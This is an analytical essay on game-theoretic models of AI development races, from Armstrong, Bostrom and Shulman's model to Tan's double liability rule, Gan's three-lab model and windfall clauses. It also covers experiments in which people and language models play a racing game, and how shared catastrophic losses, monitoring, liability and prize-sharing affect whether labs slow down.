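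The effect depends on well-connected developers earning more because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the advantage of the uneven network almost disappears. Their claim that such networks reduce the need for regulation also still uses the old measure of welfare. Outsiders would benefit from fewer unsafe developers too, but they would still want rules at risk levels where none are needed according to the model.

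### Do people respond to a private loss?

All these models assume that a large enough private loss makes developers careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other company.

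A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Playing safe moved a participant forward one step, and playing unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe play also paid more in every round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

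Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with how often they had played unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent for someone who had done so in every round.

The original plan was to compare 60 with 90 percent, the values Han and colleagues had used to illustrate the dilemma and compliance zones. Participants were expected to play safe more often at 90 percent, but 56 percent of choices were unsafe in both groups. With its standard settings, the evolutionary model predicts 98 percent unsafe play at the lower level and 2 percent at the higher one. Fernández Domingos and Han get a much better fit by adding noise, so that players experiment more and only weakly imitate success.

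The 10 percent group was added later, and 64 percent of its choices were unsafe. That figure may not show that people respond to a private loss once the difference is large enough, because South Africans made up 69 percent of this group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between risk levels are not statistically significant in the analyses that adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

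The rules of the game may explain part of the result. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that move carries a risk of 10 percent at the highest risk level and about 7 percent at the middle one. The expected earnings are 99 and 103 units, respectively, both far more than the 59 units from always playing safe. Because the two amounts are so close, players have little reason to behave differently at the two risk levels.

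Losing can also be profitable, because losers face no setback. At the 90 percent level, a participant whose rival plays unsafe in all nine rounds can expect 6.8 units from doing the same. Playing safe once means losing the race but keeping 16.6 units for certain. A participant could therefore play unsafe in eight of the nine rounds without risking a setback, so the share of unsafe choices is a poor measure of how much people fear one.

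The clearest pattern was that participants responded to each other's choices. When a participant had just played safe and was about level in the race, the odds that they would play unsafe next were roughly 1.8 times as high if their rival had just played unsafe. The payoffs in the original model also give developers an incentive to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. Even at a risk of 90 percent, a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 0.15 by playing unsafe and nothing by playing safe.

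The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, participants who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was the opposite. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, and they caution against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

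They suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure instead of focusing only on individual risk. The experiment gives some support for this, but every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. It also raises doubt about the compliance zone, where the model relies on fear of a private loss to keep developers safe. If companies reacted to risk as weakly as these participants did, they would need rules even there, though a company with billions at stake would probably think harder about a 90 percent risk than someone playing for £2.

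### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with AI models as the players. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human figure of 56 percent. Three Google models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

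Some models responded to private loss much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on almost every decision at the lowest risk level and on almost none at the highest. The Google models also became safer as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no steady response. Within each risk level, people's choices varied widely, while most models' choices stayed in a narrow range.

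Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model that gives valid answers understands the game. They ran their main test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model not among the seven compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. But it updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 percent of cases and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17 percent. Showing it the result of the relevant calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52 to 76 percent.

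The model's choices also depended on details that should not have mattered. In one test, the letters P and Q replaced the words for safe and unsafe. Changing the story around the game changed some of the model's choices when P meant safe, but none when Q did. The model had also failed a test of whether it could follow this version of the game, so its choices are weak evidence of how it weighs risk. The larger models may understand the race far better, but the main test did not include them.

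Instructions had a much stronger effect on how the AI models played than any human trait had on how people played. Across seven models, changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's preference for risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played. An AI player's caution in this game may therefore reflect the wording of its prompt more than the size of the loss it faces.

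Neither experiment gave anyone outside the race something to lose. A new experiment could add a third participant who takes no action but loses money whenever the winner suffers a setback. This would test whether players become more careful when a setback costs a stranger money.

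## What follows if a disaster hits every competitor?

In the main version of the model by Han and colleagues, a careful developer loses nothing when its careless rival suffers a setback. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier assumed that a disaster leaves every team in the race with nothing, whichever team caused it. Later models that share this assumption seem to contradict each other. In one, even the threat of an enormous disaster does not slow the race. In another, the threat of a large enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. In a third, developers race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. The models differ mainly in what they assume about the rival's behaviour, the effect of a pause, and how much developers can see of each other's progress.

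### Safety as a handicap

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing one.

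In the model, a team that builds a working AI gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, points out that a payoff of zero for everyone means the disaster affects all firms equally. It suggests this could happen if a disaster led to a complete ban on the technology, so the model does not have to be about extinction.

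Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains *esε*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

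*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Enmity makes teams less careful because it raises the value of winning. Extra teams also make them less careful, because each team is less likely to be the one whose safety matters.

The table shows the chance of disaster according to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *μ* = 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
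|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities. If they know everyone's capability, a team that is *Δ* behind the leader can overtake it by choosing a safety level just over *Δ* lower. If the leader's safety level is *s* and the enmity between teams is *e*, the trailing team's expected payoff is then about *s* − *Δ* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can go no higher than that and keep its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster.

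Extra teams do not always increase the risk. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, where ability matters much more than corner-cutting, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model with a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect successful development of the technology to leave them worse off.

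Armstrong and colleagues judge each race by its chance of disaster, so they do not have to decide whose losses count. But the teams in their model take care only because a disaster would cost them the prize. If the winner could keep its prize while outsiders suffered all the harm, safety would only lower a team's score, and every team with any enmity toward its rivals would choose a safety level of zero.

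### A race between two labs

A simpler game, with invented figures, shows what changes when different people bear the loss. Two labs each decide whether to race or wait. A lab that races alone wins a prize of 10, and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize. If both wait, each earns 4. If either or both race, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster, which forfeits the prize and causes a loss of 30.

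The chance of keeping the prize is 70 percent, so a lab racing alone can expect 7, and each of two racing labs can expect 3.5, before counting the loss of 30. The expected loss is 30 percent of 30, or 9, and each lab subtracts the share it would bear.

| Who bears the loss of 30 | Both wait | A lab races alone | A lab waits while its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
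| Both labs, 30 each | 4 | 7 − 9 = −2 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 3.5 − 9 = −5.5 |
| Only the lab that caused it | 4 | 7 − 9 = −2 | 0 | 3.5 − 4.5 = −1 |

If outsiders bear the loss, a lab always does better by racing. It earns 7 instead of 4 if its rival waits, and 3.5 instead of nothing if its rival races.

If both labs bear the loss from a disaster, each lab's best choice depends on its rival. Waiting is better if the rival waits (4 against −2), but racing is better if the rival races (−5.5 against −9). So if both labs are waiting, or both are racing, neither gains by changing course alone. This remains true if the labs split a single loss of 30 instead of losing 30 each.

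If only the lab that caused the disaster bears the loss, as in the private-loss models, waiting is always better. A lone racer would certainly be the cause of any disaster, while each of two racers would be the cause half the time, for an expected loss of 4.5 each. Racing then yields −2, compared with 4 for waiting, if the rival waits, and −1, compared with 0 for waiting, if the rival races.

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would rather wait together than race together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This makes AI executives' public statements hard to interpret. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing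 to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

A lab in the top row could sincerely say the same, since it prefers 4 to 3.5, and still break the agreement to earn 7. We would learn more by asking whether a lab would stay stopped if it could restart without being caught. A lab that expects to share the loss would say yes, and it needs only an assurance that its rival will wait. A lab that expects outsiders to bear the loss would have to say no, unless something other than its own payoff held it back, and deterring it would take a penalty of more than 3 for racing.

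### A rival that is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a country would be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human intellectual tasks. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and worth *V* to the country that deployed it, while the other country gets a share that Tan expects to be close to zero. With probability 1 − *π* there is a disaster that costs each country *D*. If the follower's share is exactly zero, the expected payoffs are

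leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The cost of disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that *I* is 10, *π* is 70 percent and *D* is 100. Each country wants to deploy first if the AI is worth more than about 14, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth more than about 57. At a value of 40, the leader deploys even though its expected loss is 12, because its expected loss would be 30 if the other country deployed first. Tan calls the range from 14 to 57 the "suicide region". Doubling *D* to 200 raises the upper limit to 100 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region.

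The middle row of the two-lab game has the same property. If the rival races, a lab bears the expected loss of 9 whether it races or waits, and racing is better by 3.5. Racing would still be better by 3.5 if each lab lost a million in the disaster.

But the cancellation happens only because Tan compares leading with following, and a follower by definition has a rival that deploys. If nobody deployed, a country would get zero, which is better than losing 12, so it would hold back as long as it expected its rival to.

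Tan also considers a country that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The disaster then no longer cancels out, which gives the country an extra reason to deploy first. If it thinks it has a 70 percent chance of success and its rival only 60 percent, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 10. That alone covers the deployment cost in the example, so it would deploy an AI of almost any value. By the same algebra, a country that thought its rival was more careful would be more willing to let it go first.

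*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, reaches the opposite result. In its model, two countries choose simultaneously between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*.

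If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also brings on the cost *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 20 percent, the gain is 18. When *c* is less than 18, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When *c* is more than 18, neither country benefits from accelerating as long as the other keeps to the normal pace.

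Yet the cost *c* cancels out in this model too if the rival accelerates, because a country then bears it either way and should accelerate as well. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this, and therefore stress the need for ways to verify what a rival is doing. Tan attributes the difference between his account and theirs to timing. In his view, they describe the situation before a race begins, while he describes a race in which the rival's acceleration is already the default.

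In practice a lab will rarely be certain what its rival will do. In the two-lab game with a loss of 30 each, waiting is better than racing by 6 if the rival waits and worse by 3.5 if it races, so waiting is the better bet if the rival is more than 37 percent likely to wait. With a loss of 100 each, that threshold falls to 11 percent. With a loss of 10 each, waiting is no better than racing even if the rival is certain to wait. A bigger shared disaster therefore encourages restraint unless a lab is certain that its rival will race.

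This weakens Tan's conclusion that "warning shots", meaning disasters that don't threaten human survival, would fail to deter the race. Such a disaster would leave the prize intact, as Tan says, but it could raise both sides' estimate of the shared loss and so make each more likely to expect the other to stop. It also weakens his argument that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. If mutual waiting is already stable, an agreement can work by changing what the labs expect of each other.

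Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with AGI arriving at random. Each round without AGI brings the countries some income from ordinary progress. Countries can then keep to the careful pace even when the first-mover gain exceeds the shared cost, if that pace earns more per round than racing and they don't expect AGI soon. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and the first-mover gain exceeds the shared cost by 8, the careful pace needs to earn about 0.9 more per round. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to earn 8 more. Countries can therefore start racing just because they believe AGI is near.

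### When one lab's pause lowers the danger

In both models, holding back does not protect a country from a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues list this among their limitations: they assume that one accelerating country is enough to create the full risk.

Suppose instead that the risk in the two-lab game is 30 percent if both labs race and 20 percent if only one does. A lab might, for example, make fewer mistakes when no rival is racing against it. The table shows what a lab can expect at three sizes of shared loss.

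| Loss to each lab | If the rival waits: wait / race | If the rival races: wait / race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 / 6 | −2 / 0.5 | Both race |
| 30 | 4 / 2 | −6 / −5.5 | Both race, or both wait |
| 100 | 4 / −12 | −20 / −26.5 | Both wait |

With a loss of 100, a lab should wait even if it is certain its rival will race, because waiting reduces its own expected loss by 10, while racing would add only 3.5 in expected winnings. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, so the outcome Tan considers inevitable disappears once the shared loss exceeds 35.

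*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the same three-part pattern in a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the limit that safety research has reached. Beyond that limit, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and it ends both firms' profits. The firms can "pace", which means they advance only as fast as the safety limit does.

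A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

Suppose a firm at full speed adds 40 percent a year to its own profit and takes 20 percent from its rival's. Suppose also that safety research moves at half speed and that the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the limit. The cutoffs are then 10 and 20 percent a year.

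When the hazard is below 10 percent, the firms race. If both go at full speed instead of pacing, each gains an extra 10 percent a year in profit growth, which outweighs the hazard. Above 20 percent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead can slow to the safe speed and escape the hazard for as long as its rival stays behind, losing only 20 percent a year in growth. Between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 5 and 10 percent when it moves at three-quarters of full speed.

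In this model, the danger depends on the most advanced AI in existence, so a firm can reduce it by pausing only if that firm is ahead. If the firm is level with a rival or far behind, the rival carries on and the danger remains.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven positions can lead to a different result. It compares two countries that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Each country has one threshold for pausing when its rival pauses and another when its rival races. Depending on the estimated harm from a catastrophe, both countries may pause, both may race, or they may need trust to reach a mutual pause. In a fourth case, the front-runner pauses because it expects to win anyway, which gives an opening to the laggard, who races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

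Something similar happens in the two-lab game if the risk of disaster is only 10 percent when one lab races alone, and each lab loses 30 in a disaster. If its rival waits, a lab can expect 6 from racing and 4 from waiting, so it does better to race. If its rival races, it can expect −5.5 from racing and −3 from waiting, so it does better to wait. One lab therefore races and the other waits. When one lab's pause makes racing much safer, it also makes racing more attractive to the other lab.

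Whether a pause by one side would lower the danger depends on the technology and can't be worked out from game theory. In simulations of a race between two countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80 percent if both go at full speed. If only the leading country pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the chance falls to 29 percent, nearly as low as the 27 percent when both pause for that long. If the leader paused for more than 12 months, the follower would overtake it.

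These figures assume that the dangerous period ends for everyone when the first country gets through it. If the follower must still go through its own dangerous period, a pause achieves very little. A mutual pause of 24 months leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79 percent in that case, compared with 7 percent under the first assumption. Anyone who trusts a leader's pause to protect the world therefore has to explain how the leader's safe AI would protect people from the follower's unsafe one.

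### What the labs can see

Firms often use new AI models internally long before releasing them. In an extension of their September model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model becomes visible to the rival, brings in profit and creates risk only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then build up a lead before the rival finds out and responds. With a delay of one year and safety research at half speed, it gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed development.

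Suppose the firms in the earlier example discount future profit at 25 percent a year. At a hazard of 11 percent a year, just above the lower cutoff, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about eight months. At 15 percent, they can tolerate a delay of about four years because both have more to fear from a race. At or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any delay, but below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a very short delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

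Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, which makes monitoring even more important. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they do not race forever, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from further progress and each knows the other is rational. A firm can stop first because it knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a very long delay, racing forever becomes self-enforcing because neither gains by stopping alone, and disaster is certain.

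Faster monitoring can also backfire if a firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. The firm is then tempted to keep going until it confirms that the rival has stopped, and faster monitoring makes this more attractive by shortening the wait. When trust is moderate, an improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, although a large enough improvement restores it.

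This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams learn how capable their rivals are and choose a safety level only once. A team that discovers a close competitor cuts back on safety, and nobody can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down or sped up, and they can do the same. Evidence that a rival has stopped is reassuring, though news that it is one month behind may be alarming. Tan similarly warns that near the finish, perfect monitoring could prompt a lagging country to deploy an unsafe system before its rival wins.

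A monitoring scheme might therefore do better to confirm that companies are keeping to an agreed limit without revealing exactly how capable each company's models are. That may be difficult, since an inspector usually has to measure a model's capability to check that it is below the limit.

### Losses the racers do not count

In the September model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. Whether firms count those losses matters most below the lower cutoff, where both prefer to race and neither monitoring nor an agreement would slow them down. In the example, the firms would race at a hazard of 8 percent a year, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years at that rate is 55 percent.

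Tan's measure of what is best for society also leaves out the public. He adds up the two players' payoffs, so a disaster counts as 2*D*. In the earlier example, where *D* is 100, deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together once the AI is worth more than 100. If the rest of the world would lose another 800 and gain nothing from success, the AI would have to be worth about 443. He proposes remedies, including a financial penalty and sharing the prize, that target the lower figure.

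It also matters whether the players are companies or countries. If a government counts its citizens' deaths as its own loss, its payoffs would include much of the harm that a company could treat as external. The finding that a large enough disaster makes restraint stable is therefore more plausible for governments, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of development in their countries. But about four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, and the payoffs of a race between those two countries don't include harm to the people who live elsewhere.

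A company may have too little to lose for that finding to apply. In the two-lab game, where the prize is 10, waiting becomes stable only if a disaster costs each lab more than 10 on top of the forfeited prize. A start-up that has staked everything on winning may have little else to lose. If the forfeited prize is a lab's only loss, waiting is stable only when the risk of disaster exceeds 60 percent, because a lab racing alone then expects less than the 4 it would get by waiting. At lower risks, a lab run purely for profit would race even if its rival had stopped, unless its managers counted their own lives or other people's as part of the cost.

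## Would making developers pay be enough to slow a race?

Liability could make a lab count other people's losses even if its managers did not care about them. But labs also race because the first to finish wins a large prize, which liability does not remove. The economist Li Gan (2026) separates these two reasons for racing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three competing labs. In the model, the labs race through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the three labs as a group, they would take 69 months.

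### How the model works

The stretch begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each lab chooses what share of its computing power, or compute, to spend on capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up the research. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes about three.

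The hazard comes partly from running an AI of a given capability, which adds risk for as long as the AI runs, and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab is therefore exposed to danger for more months but knows more about safety when it reaches each level.

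Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. At full speed the total hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. One more month of delay would lower the hazard by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps its ordinary business and one also wins the prize, which is worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

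Finishing a month sooner raises the value of a lab's future income by 0.25 percent. It also improves the lab's chance of taking the prize from its rivals, which is worth another 2.5 percent. The lab weighs this total gain of 2.75 percent against only a third of the loss its speed could cause, because the other two-thirds would fall on its rivals. So it accepts a month's delay only if that lowers the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

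A month's delay is worthwhile for the three labs together if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25 percent, because together they count the whole loss and one of them will win the prize anyway.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest for the prize, the unborne hazard (the part of the loss that falls on rivals), or both. The 37-month figure follows from his formula.

| What each lab responds to | Hazard reduction it demands for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
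|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and a third of the loss | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest, and the whole loss to all labs | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the loss | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each lab count its rivals' losses, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

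The order in which Gan removes the two forces matters because they multiply each other. The contest adds 2.5 percentage points to the hazard reduction that a lab demands if it counts the whole loss, but 7.5 points if it counts only a third. Whichever force Gan removes first is credited with the extra 5 points.

The contest explains less when the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

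| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance under a common rule | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 4% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

In the lower-risk case, making labs count one another's losses would by itself cut the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to about 8 percent. Removing only the contest would cut it to about 10 percent, so liability might reduce the risk slightly more.

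This reversal arises partly because Gan infers the strength of the contest instead of measuring it. He assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough to produce that choice. When a catastrophe is less likely, a weaker contest is enough to make labs race that fast, so he infers a weaker one.

The other main inputs are assumptions too. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offers them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the labs reach the end of the stretch. His percentages describe this scenario and do not estimate how real labs behave. The finding that the prize and the hazard that labs do not bear reinforce each other is more robust, because it follows from the structure of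 the model.

The model also leaves out losses to anyone outside the labs and benefits to customers. In it, the only risk a racing lab ignores is the risk to its rivals. The 69-month pace is therefore the best for the labs, but it may be too fast for the public, although people who would gain from earlier AI would count the delay as a loss.

In this model, liability would make labs much more willing to delay if it also covered outsiders' losses, but no lab could pay for them. Suppose outsiders would lose nine times as much as the three labs together, and each lab had to count everyone's losses as its own. The hazard reduction that a lab demands for a month's delay would fall from 2.75 percent to about 0.28 percent, nearly the same as under the common rule, even though the prize would still be there to win. But each lab would have to stand to lose 30 times what it is worth. Since a catastrophe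 in the model destroys everything the lab owns, a court could not collect damages afterwards, and the threat of damages would not deter the lab.

### Collecting the money beforehand

Tan tries to solve this problem by collecting the money before anything goes wrong. In his model of two countries, the size of a shared disaster does not deter either from deploying first, because each would suffer the same loss if the other deployed. A liability that falls only on the country that deploys can deter it, because that country avoids the liability by not deploying.

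In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each country 100. Each country wants to deploy first once the AI is worth more than about 14, but the two countries together gain only if it is worth more than 100. If the country that deploys also owes 200 after a disaster, its expected payment is 60, and the threshold for deploying rises from about 14 to 100.

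Tan calls this the "double liability rule" because the payment is twice the loss to each country. If each country would lose 100, a liability of 100 would not be enough. The deploying country's own loss cancels out, so the liability has to equal both countries' combined losses, which is 200. If the rest of the world would lose another 800, the right payment is 1,000.

Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but he points out that a smaller sum would still help. In the example, a liability of 50 raises the threshold from 14 to about 36. He expects liability to work best for severe disasters that society survives.

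He proposes that developers put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deployment. They would forfeit the money if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. He writes that liability imposed only after extinction would be useless, since "there will be no one alive to pay out".

This proposal needs less money than Tan's formula suggests. Under the formula, a country pays only if there is a disaster, while with the escrow account it loses the money either way. In the example, losing 60 for certain deters as much as a 30 percent chance of owing 200. The same is true of larger harms. No AI company could pay for $1 trillion of damage, but a 1 percent chance of causing it would justify a charge of $10 billion, which Anthropic could pay from the $131 billion it had on hand in October.

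The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the risk in advance, and Weil objects to a tax for the same reason. Courts could avoid the estimate by adding punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents, but this works only if smaller accidents happen before a large one.

Tan's collateral also works more like a safety rule with a huge fine than like strict liability. A certified developer forfeits nothing, so it does not pay for any danger the certifier missed or tolerated. A government could impose such a scheme on companies, but two rival countries have no higher authority to hold their deposits.

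*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) suggests another way to collect money in advance. An intermediary would arrange deals between labs to share compute and data, and charge a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress these deals bring. Labs would use the intermediary because dealing directly is costly and because cheating would exclude them from future deals. But a lab that raced alone would not pay the fee, since it would make no deals.

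### Sharing the prize

Even a large liability may not stop a country that expects the winner to dominate the world, so Tan also considers giving the loser part of the prize. By his formula, the loser in the example above would have to receive about 43 percent of the AI's value to raise the threshold for deploying first to 100. If the countries split the value equally, neither would gain anything by being first.

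Sharing has one clear advantage over liability when nobody knows how bad a disaster would be: the correct share depends less on the size of the loss. If the loss to each country doubles to 200, the correct liability doubles to 400, but the loser's share has to rise only from 43 to 46 percent.

But sharing does not make the racers count anyone else's loss. Suppose again that a disaster would mean a loss of 800 for the rest of the world. The world then benefits from deployment only if the AI is worth more than about 443. With an equal split, a country can still expect to gain by deploying once the AI is worth more than about 114. It would no longer rush to beat its rival, but it would deploy far too early for everybody else.

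Companies could share the prize through a windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an advance commitment to donate a significant amount of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. The clause was meant mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues add it to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and find that it could also make the race safer.

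A team that would have to give most of the prize away has less reason to cut its safety level in order to win. Let *e* be the teams' enmity, *τ* the share of the prize they pledge, and *d* how bad they consider the donation, on a scale where 0 is as good as keeping the money and 1 is as bad as a disaster. The teams then behave as if their enmity were only

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

In the earlier case, the leader is 0.2 ahead, has an enmity of 1 and accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster. If *d* is 0.3, pledging 85 percent of the prize cuts its effective enmity to about 0.2, so it can be fully safe and still stay ahead. It is then certain to win the prize. It keeps only 15 percent, and the rest goes to causes, where it values the money at 70 percent of what it would be worth to keep. Its payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.74.

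The firms can benefit without knowing who is ahead. In one example with two evenly matched firms and a 23 percent risk of disaster, pledging the whole prize removes the risk. Both firms gain if they consider the donation no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety.

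Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up its profits while its rivals keep theirs. Making the winner keep its promise to share is harder. They acknowledge that a firm with such a large windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, and much the same objection applies to liability after a catastrophe. They also assume that the winner can divide the prize and hand it over, which is plausible for profits but less so for military or political power.

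The result also depends on the firms sharing the loss. They choose full safety because a disaster would destroy a prize they all value, even when most of it would go to charity. If outsiders bore the whole loss and the prize survived, a full pledge would remove the reason to cut corners but give no firm a reason to spend money on safety.

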